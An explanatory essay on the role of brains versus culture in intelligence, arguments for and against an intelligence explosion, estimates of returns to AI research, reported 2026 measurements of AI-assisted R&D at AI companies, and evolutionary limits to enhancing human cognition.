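People who worked alone for 52 rounds, the same total as four generations, did worse than the groups with visible scores but better than the groups with hidden scores. Learning from others therefore beat long practice only when people could tell who was worth copying.

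About 13 per cent of the people who worked alone at the start had already found gnome sort. The populations made this rare discovery common, which raised the average a great deal but did not clearly take them beyond the best individuals.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich drew the broader conclusion from the study that cultural evolution produces "new cognitive tools" as well as better technology (quoted in Bownds, 2022, *Humans don't have culture because we're smart*). On this view, a sorting method or a number system is part of what makes a person intelligent. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, use "the myth of the heroic brain" for the opposite assumption, that our intelligence comes from the power of individual brains. The experiments support Henrich's claim that culture can make people more capable. But all the participants had human brains, so the experiments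 can't show how much a better brain would add.

### How small populations might lose skills

*Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) shows how people with limited time and ability can build up information over generations. But copying also loses information, and in 2004 Henrich proposed a model of how that loss could make a whole population less skilled.

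In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or insight. A larger population has more chances of such a rare success. The average skill changes in each generation by

β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied, and β measures how widely the results vary. Skill declines if *N* is too small. If α is five times β, about 83 people are enough to keep a skill going. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,500, so harder skills need larger populations.

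Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The archaeological record suggests that its few thousand people stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to keep its more difficult skills.

Critics question both the model and the example. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the effect of population size depends on doubtful assumptions, such as that learners can identify and copy the most skilled person. They also pointed out that surveys of traditional societies don't consistently find more complex tools in larger populations. Others think Tasmanians gave up some technologies because they no longer needed them, or because hunting gave a better return than fishing.

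The experimental evidence is more favourable to Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that technology is more likely to accumulate improvements in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk. So population size can matter, even if it doesn't explain what happened in Tasmania. A successor that copied its knowledge exactly would avoid this kind of loss, even if there were few copies.

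### Chollet on intelligence and its setting

In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were vastly more intelligent than we are. The AI researcher François Chollet argued against this idea in his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that nobody can increase intelligence indefinitely by improving a brain alone, because intelligence works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture.

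Chollet based part of his case on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the average includes worlds with no patterns at all, whereas in our world the past is a guide to the future.

He illustrated this with coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal for one biased coin. A second starts with no information about the coin and, after seeing *M* heads and *N* tails, gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67 per cent. The second predictor soon does almost as well as the first on that biased coin, and much better on most others. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the formula would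 miss. Each of the three predicts well in a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and the theorem does not imply that people are the most general learners possible.

Chollet also wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that people can learn to fly aircraft, although they didn't evolve to do so, and could probably learn to control a robot octopus. Human children nearly always grow up among people, so there was little selection for brains that could develop normally alone. The isolated children's failure to develop shows that a human brain needs culture, but it doesn't show that every possible mind needs as much.

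In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet makes a similar point. He calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually brings little benefit. There must be some limit of this kind, because nobody can learn a coin's exact bias from ten tosses, but we can't infer from this how close humans are to it. Towell thinks the argument is mostly wrong.

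### What exceptional people can tell us

Chollet next argued that if brains were decisive, people with very high IQs would solve problems everyone else thought impossible, and they mostly don't. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." A genius born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little to learn from.

In a blog post on the dispute, the computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agreed. He noted that the people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and cited the child prodigy William James Sidis, who never lived up to his early promise. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* adds examples from the history of invention. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Malthus and studying tropical species. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam engine in ancient times but didn't have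 the metallurgy to build strong boilers.

Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered Chollet by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky himself replied that even these people had ordinary human brains with small differences, not brains 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. Nor could they have had some complicated new mental ability. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build up the ability.

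This reply seems right. Comparing people who grew up in the same culture is a fair way to test how much brains matter, but it covers only a small range of brains, so we can infer little from it about machines far outside that range. Limited evidence also weakens the chimpanzee argument, which relies on a single comparison between two species that differ in many ways besides brain size.

Yudkowsky also proposed testing arguments like Chollet's by asking whether they would have ruled out humans. A chimpanzee sceptic could have said that no chimpanzee had ever built a rocket, that the environment limits every animal and that a cleverer ape would achieve little. The sceptic would have been wrong, but would have seemed right for the hundreds of thousands of years that humans existed before they built rockets. A successor might not have to wait, since it could read the books and papers that took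 humans so long to produce.

### Does civilisation do the improving?

Chollet concluded that civilisation, rather than any individual, improves itself. In his view, no one person can build an AI more intelligent than a human, although billions of people working over centuries may. He argued that an AI would also be unable to build a better one alone and would only contribute to the joint effort.

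Yudkowsky objected that a single agent can outdo the work of many people. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. AlphaGo Zero surpassed what generations of Go players had learned. As with building AI, many people had worked on the same problem in these examples, but chess and Go have exact rules. Kasparov's opponents also had to agree on one plan, which groups do badly, while AI researchers can work on and test many parts separately.

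Chollet also claimed that brains were never an important bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if researchers could think a thousand times faster but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. There is no evidence for that number, but it is hard to believe the extra speed would make no difference.

Chollet's last claim was that science improves at a steady rate even though it keeps producing better tools. Barak disagreed on this point. He thinks science has been speeding up because each advance helps with others, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, but he broadly agreed that physics, mathematics and medicine haven't sped up recently, which he blamed on bureaucracy. Economic output also depends on the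 number of workers and machines, so its growth isn't a direct measure of how well people solve problems.

Barak argues that, whoever is right, a simulated population of average humans would make discoveries faster than we do if someone could give it more people and run it at a higher speed. So even if all the improvement comes from culture, machines could still surpass us by developing a culture of their own.

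### Other animals learn, but none builds a better learner

A related argument, which Hall calls the argument from animals, compares humans with animals in general. Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and cats house-train their kittens. But each species can form only certain kinds of ideas, and chimpanzees could never build anything as intelligent as themselves. Humans are animals too, and children learn rapidly in fixed phases before settling into a stable understanding of the world. If every known intelligence has a limit, anyone who believes in an intelligence without one has to explain how it could work.

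Humans share with the other species an evolved brain that is good at learning particular things. The argument fails if humans also have a more general ability, and Hall thinks they do. We can't picture a four-dimensional object, for instance, but we can describe one with mathematics and work out its properties. Hall also argues that the difference in results is too great for a slightly better version of an ape's brain to explain.

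His other example is the Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10 per cent larger than ours. By his account, their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans reaching Europe. He admits that some of his information was already out of date when he wrote. The example suggests that brain size alone doesn't determine how much a species invents, but it doesn't show that Neanderthals lacked a general ability to learn. They lived in small, scattered groups, so Henrich's model would predict slow progress even if their brains were as good as ours.

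### Have humans crossed a threshold?

Hall suggests that there may be a level of general learning ability, which he calls universality, above which a mind can improve itself without limit. He compares it with computing, where any universal computer can run every program another can, given enough time and memory. If humans have reached the equivalent level in learning, a successor might be faster and remember more, but we could eventually understand anything it discovered.

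He thinks the best evidence is the open-ended learning of the scientific community. He suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, since a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and only about one per cent of people become scientists or engineers. These figures are weak evidence, because careers also depend on schooling, money and interest. The record of science is better evidence, but it would look the same if there were a limit we hadn't yet reached.

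Even if Hall is right, a discovery that took a machine a week might take humanity a million years.

Henrich's model suggests another kind of threshold, which depends on the population as well as its members' brains. Suppose 1,000 people learn from each other. If α is 7.6 times β, their average skill falls by 115β over 1,000 generations. If α is 7.4 times β, it rises by 85β. So copying that is less than three per cent better is enough to make skill rise instead of fall.

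If something like this happened to our ancestors, a small improvement in the brain could have produced a huge difference without making individuals much more intelligent. The gap between humans and chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to what the next improvement would bring. A successor already above the threshold couldn't gain by crossing it again, although it might progress much faster from there.

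### Separating brain from culture

A proper test would change either the mind or the culture and keep the other the same. This is hard to do with people, because their brains are so similar and nobody can raise children in isolation for an experiment. It is easier with machines, because developers can train a small and a large language model on the same text, which is like giving the same culture to two different brains. The larger model usually does better, so a more powerful learner gets more out of the same human knowledge. But many tests of these models cover tasks that people have already written about, so they can't measure how much further such a learner could go on its own.

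The opposite test would start some copies of a model with the notes and programs that earlier copies had left, and start others without them but with the same amount of computing. If only the copies with notes kept improving, that would support Chollet's view that accumulated knowledge matters more than the individual mind. If a better model without notes soon overtook them, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

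A culture may also fail to retain a solution introduced by a more capable mind. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes an experiment that placed an algorithm in a chain of human learners. The people immediately after the algorithm did better, but the improvement soon faded further down the chain, possibly because human biases led people to abandon the algorithm's solution.

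## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A more capable mind could probably make better use of what people already know, but building one doesn't guarantee a long series of successors. Alexander showed that some chains of successors have to end. Other chains could go on forever and still gain little capability overall, because each successor improves on the last by less and less.

### Good's argument

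In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that many improvements would follow in quick succession. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than any person could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected by 2000, would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

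In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out a step that Good skipped. If people designed the first machine and it is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than any they could make, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

This step may fail if a large group built the machine. Good compared the machine with any one person, and a machine that outperforms each of its makers but not the whole group might be unable to design a better one. Many copies working as a team might manage it, if they are cheap to run. Good's argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be.

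### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divided the argument into premises so that critics would have to say which one they rejected:

1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If they do, an AI more intelligent than the cleverest human will soon follow.
3. If that happens, an AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse will soon follow.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He added the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, shortage or decision to stop gets in the way.

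For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster with foresight. He later gave this argument less weight, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it rarely evolves elsewhere.

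The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation produces the same brain. But people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. The method doesn't have to be extendible without limit, because this premise requires only a small step past the most intelligent human.

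The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some measure and the best machine they can design scores 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, so if the thesis holds, it can design a machine at least 10 per cent better than the best people can design, with a score of at least 121. The next machine scores at least 133. At this rate, reaching 100 times the human score takes 49 generations.

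Chalmers's argument requires two linked abilities, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. The first, such as programming, must improve the ability to create more of itself. The second must be something people care about, and it must rise along with the first. But the first could grow enormously without the second. For example, machines might become superb at writing programs that write programs and still be poor at making peace.

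The choice of scale also matters, as Chalmers acknowledges. A claim about percentage gains means little unless it is clear what the percentages measure. On a scale that uses the logarithms of the same scores, people score 2, the first machine scores 2.041 and the second 2.083. The gains are about 2 per cent and shrink each time, although the machines are the same. After 50 generations the score has roughly doubled, whereas on the original scale it has risen more than a hundredfold.

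### What the gains add up to

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle within the process. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this pattern with steady gains and with gains equal to 10 per cent divided by the generation number. Each figure gives the final capability as a multiple of the starting level.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 1,000 |
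|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | about 10⁴¹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | 2.1 |

In the second row, every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. In the third row, capability has no upper limit, but would take about six billion generations to increase tenfold. Both rows begin with gains of 10 per cent and then 5 per cent, so someone who had seen only those two gains couldn't tell which series they were observing.

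Speed can make up for some of this. Suppose each generation also doubles the speed of the designers, and the first takes two years. The second takes one year, the third six months, and the total never exceeds four years, even for infinitely many generations. Chalmers combines this "speed explosion" with steady 10 per cent gains to get unlimited intelligence in four years, though he notes that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere. Greater speed wouldn't help the second series, which gains 21 per cent in total however quickly it runs. In the third series, capability takes about 600 generations to double, and speed would have to double about 600 times in that period, which no physical machine could do.

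An intelligence that stayed at a fixed level could still change the world if it ran at enormous speed. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in years. Hall's example of a faster human mind raised the same possibility on a smaller scale.

### One example of a great designer

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by suggesting that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he argued that Turing's ability to design things was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

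In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that one example can't establish a law of growth. Turing also worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so high returns then are compatible with diminishing returns later.

Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't clear that the difference in design ability between him and them was small. The computers had little or no ability to design anything, so we can't infer from Turing's success whether a better designer would produce a successor that is better still at design.

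These objections defeat the example but don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers could drop intelligence and ask only whether better programmers can write programs that are better programmers. That version is more plausible, but it still needs evidence. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that his case might depend largely on it.

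He also repeated a parody that a teacher told him after a talk at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would believe this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. Designers of machines have more freedom because they can replace the pupil's brain. But Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so that form alone isn't enough to make it convincing.

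### McDermott and the problems that stay hard

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each gain is exponentially smaller than the last, the series will reach a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that shrinking gains can't occur in his argument, because it counts a machine as the next generation only if it improves on its maker by at least a fixed amount. But if gains do shrink in practice, then at some point no machine can build the next generation as Chalmers defines it.

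McDermott's other argument relied on the conjecture that two classes of problems, P and NP, are different. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP. For problems in P, it can also find a solution quickly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them. McDermott argued that an extendible method would have to keep producing programs that quickly solved larger and larger problems of this hard kind. If P and NP differ, no such method exists.

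Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P and NP probably differ, but replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require them to be equal. A program only has to improve until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve the hardest NP problems quickly either. For instance, a delivery company can beat its competitors without finding the shortest possible route. Muehlhauser later said that McDermott had accepted this answer.

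Hard problems can still cause diminishing returns. If each extra stop on a route doubles the time needed to find the shortest route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more stops in the same time. How much this slows a series of successors depends on how often they need exact solutions to such problems rather than good approximations.

### Tools, chips and the fishing pond

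People have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and chip designers use computers built from the last generation of chips to design the next. Hanson and Naam point out that neither process led to runaway progress. Every improvement helped with later ones, but progress still took people, factories and time.

Hanson's own figures show that such loops can speed up greatly over long periods. He estimates that the human population doubled about every hundred thousand years when people foraged and every thousand years once they farmed. In the past century, the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Hanson concluded that ordinary growth would eventually produce superintelligence. He also cited the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers answered that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the gap between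 a human and a mouse, and that he was asking how soon such a gap could appear.

Thorstad argues that even when acceleration is real, we can't infer from it how long it will last. World population, for example, grew so quickly for part of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population in 2026, but growth then slowed.

His main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are in shallow water and bite easily, but the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s they won fewer than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, companies kept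 doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by putting far more people and money into research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

Thorstad argues that more intelligent researchers would still face diminishing returns, because the easiest improvements are found first and the remaining ones are harder for anyone to find. But if each improvement made the researchers sufficiently more capable, they might find improvements at an increasing rate even as the remaining ones became harder to find. Whether this happens depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

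### How economists measure the returns

Economists can compare the two with a single number, the returns parameter. For software, it is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles how much research the same computers can do. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

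| Returns parameter | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a parameter of 2, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 41 per cent more total research. Since the researchers now work twice as fast, they finish sooner. With a parameter of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much total research, so it takes longer than the last even though the researchers work twice as fast. The dividing line is 1, where progress neither speeds up nor slows down. In every row, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the one before.

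By Bloom's figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That gives a returns parameter of about 5, well above 1. If chips had done all the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, these returns would have been enough for a runaway loop. But people did most of the thinking, and their number didn't double every two years. So the history of chips doesn't show that a loop would fail if machines replaced the people.

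However, doubling the number of transistors may not double the amount of research. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The chess rating scale is logarithmic, though. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But we can't work out from those odds how many more discoveries a better system would make.

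For software, the estimates fall both above and below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model of an intelligence explosion used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table, growth is steady at 1 and already accelerates at 1.2, so a range this wide leaves it largely unclear whether software progress would accelerate.

A well-documented example of software progress is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole speed-up would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Contributors said they spent most of their time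 on ideas that failed. METR also had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, and found that AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

Research at the edge of what people know is a hard test for AI. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first, but then people have to pick the rest. To keep speeding up research, an agent would have to solve harder problems as well as work faster.

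### What slows the rest of the process

The returns parameter is based on the assumption that research can expand as fast as the software improves. Thorstad gives a reason to doubt this. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For AI, that remaining tenth might be training runs, new chips, experiments or decisions that people insist on making themselves.

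In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include both these bottlenecks and the feedback in one calculation. They work out when improvements would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause changes by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities of the links in each loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops. If the total is greater than 1, progress speeds up by itself.

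Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that each extra 1 per cent of capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 2 per cent. Each 1 per cent improvement then speeds up the search by 0.5 × 2, or 1 per cent. But if using up the easy ideas also slows the search by 0.3 per cent, the net speed-up is only 0.7 per cent, which is too little to maintain the pace of progress unless developers add researchers or computers. So even AI that did all the research wouldn't necessarily cause the explosion that Good assumed.

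Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, makes that research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet sustaining itself but seems to be getting stronger, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

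They also distinguish narrow ability from broad ability. AI might become much better at making AI programs run efficiently without becoming much better at medicine or management. Chalmers had the same worry, that the abilities people care about might not rise along with the one that improves itself.

Rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a reproduction number similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

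R = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2. If half the gain survives, R is 0.75 and the effect of an improvement fades from one development cycle to the next. If better testing lets 80 per cent survive, R is 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI itself is no more capable.

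Hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress in this model without changing R. A company could therefore improve its systems very quickly with R below 1, or slowly with R just above it. R can also rise above 1 for a while and then fall as the remaining discoveries get harder. Several companies that learn from each other might together have an R above 1 even if none does alone.

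*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter test for self-improvement. Each successor must make a further improvement of similar size with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. By this test, a company that makes twice as much progress with four times as much computing power might not be improving itself.

### What AI developers have measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) emphasises that none of the work counted as fully autonomous. The share also doesn't measure how much time Claude saved, which could be little if it led tasks that people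 already finished quickly.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output doesn't rise in proportion to code, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase implies coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

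OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company says people remain central to the work.

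None of these figures directly measures the speed of progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of that speed. In May, METR (2026) said the evidence in the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. One problem was that the evidence included a small staff survey, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

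METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to confidential data and unreleased models. In November 2026, it found that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called this figure uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

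Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have overestimated, but bottlenecks could also explain much of the difference between that figure and the speedup in building models overall. If AI made half the work of building a model 12 times faster and didn't affect the other half, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster.

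METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Anthropic redacted part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check all of it.

This is much better evidence of acceleration than a count of code or a survey, and it is more recent than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. But it doesn't contradict their conclusion, because AI can double the speed of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Testing for that would require knowing whether the next gain of the same size would take less time with the same number of researchers and chips. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important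 stages of training, so machines at Anthropic have not begun to build their successors without people.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together, and several of them supported him. Nvidia's chief executive and the US president opposed the idea.

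## Why evolution has not already made us smarter

People could try to produce a more capable successor by improving the human brain, perhaps with a drug or a genetic change, instead of building a machine. But natural selection has been acting on human brains for hundreds of thousands of years. If a simple change made people cleverer, and cleverness helped them survive and raise children, the change should already have spread. Anyone who proposes such a change therefore has to explain why we don't have it.

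### The Algernon argument

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) stated this puzzle as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which a mouse becomes brilliant after brain surgery, then declines and dies.

He reasoned that any single mutation that could greatly increase intelligence has probably happened already. If it had brought only benefits, it would have spread through the population. We don't see that it has, so its side effects must have outweighed its benefits.

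The argument's weak point is the claim that every useful mutation has already had a chance to spread. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed that even a helpful new mutation usually disappears by chance while only a few people carry it. A mutation that raises the expected number of surviving children by 0.1 per cent has about a one in 500 chance of lasting, compared with about one in six for a mutation that raises it by 10 per cent. So the argument is fairly strong for changes that would have helped our ancestors a great deal, but weak for small improvements.

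The word "simple" is also ambiguous. Swallowing a pill is simple, but a body might need many new genes to make the same drug. Humans never evolved to produce penicillin, although it would have saved a huge number of lives. The argument depends on how few mutations an improvement would take, which may have little to do with how easily a doctor could provide it.

Yudkowsky thought enhancement was still possible under his rule. He compared the rule to Murphy's law, which engineers have to plan around, and wrote that people can get around it, but only deliberately. They might combine several changes that are each harmful alone, or accept a side effect that hinders the spread of genes but doesn't matter to people. In *The Algernon Argument*, the writer Gwern (2010) applied the rule to drugs and supplements meant to improve the mind. He expected most of them to do little, with stimulants among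 the exceptions.

### Where people might do better than selection

Gwern also drew on a method for finding exceptions. Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) poses what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, which is to ask of any proposed improvement why we haven't already evolved to be that way. They compare evolution to a great engineer and humans to a mediocre mechanic, who could never design a car but can still fit one with better tyres for icy roads. They describe three kinds of good answer to the challenge.

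Conditions may have changed since our brains evolved. Our ancestors needed to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision, and they rarely needed to ignore everything except one dull object. Someone who works on spreadsheets has the opposite needs. A drug that improves concentration could therefore be useful now, even if it would have been dangerous then. Bostrom and Sandberg make the same argument about giving the brain more energy, since most people in rich countries can easily eat more to supply it. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. We could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists don't fully understand.

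People may also want something that selection doesn't favour. Greater mathematical ability might be good for us even if it led people to spend their twenties proving theorems and to have fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg want anyone proposing such an enhancement to name a plausible way it would have reduced reproduction, rather than just say that our values differ from reproductive success. The proposer must also decide that the enhancement is worth this drawback. If nobody can name a plausible way, the hidden drawback may be something we would mind very much, such as a disease that takes decades to appear.

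Finally, evolution may have had no way to produce the improvement. Living cells can't make silicon chips, so nobody is born with one in their brain, however useful it would be. Selection can also fail to produce an improvement that needs several changes if those changes are harmful until all of them are in place.

Evolution may not have had enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them. They describe the mutation as recessive, so it would help only people who inherit it from both parents, but their figure fits a mutation that also helps people with a single copy. A recessive mutation would take around ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

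Some gene variants help at one age and do harm at another. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that people could have the variant as children and switch it off later. Evolution could in principle produce such a switch too, but it might take a very long time.

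Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that this method assumes evolution makes organisms nearly perfect. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make the method too cautious, because people would reject some safe improvements. The reply works if the explanation for the missing trait is true, but a plausible story about life on the savannah is easy to invent, and a false one could make a harmful drug look safe. Bostrom and colleagues don't intend the method to replace clinical trials, and it seems most useful for deciding what to test and which side effects to look for.

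### When to stop trying

Psychologists Hills and Hertwig (2011) argue in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* that more of a useful ability isn't always better, even for a single task. Their main example is persistence. Someone picking berries finds plenty at first, then fewer as the bush empties. If they leave each bush too soon, they spend most of their time walking, and if they stay too long, they waste time on a nearly bare bush. A student deciding when to give up on an exam question faces the same problem.

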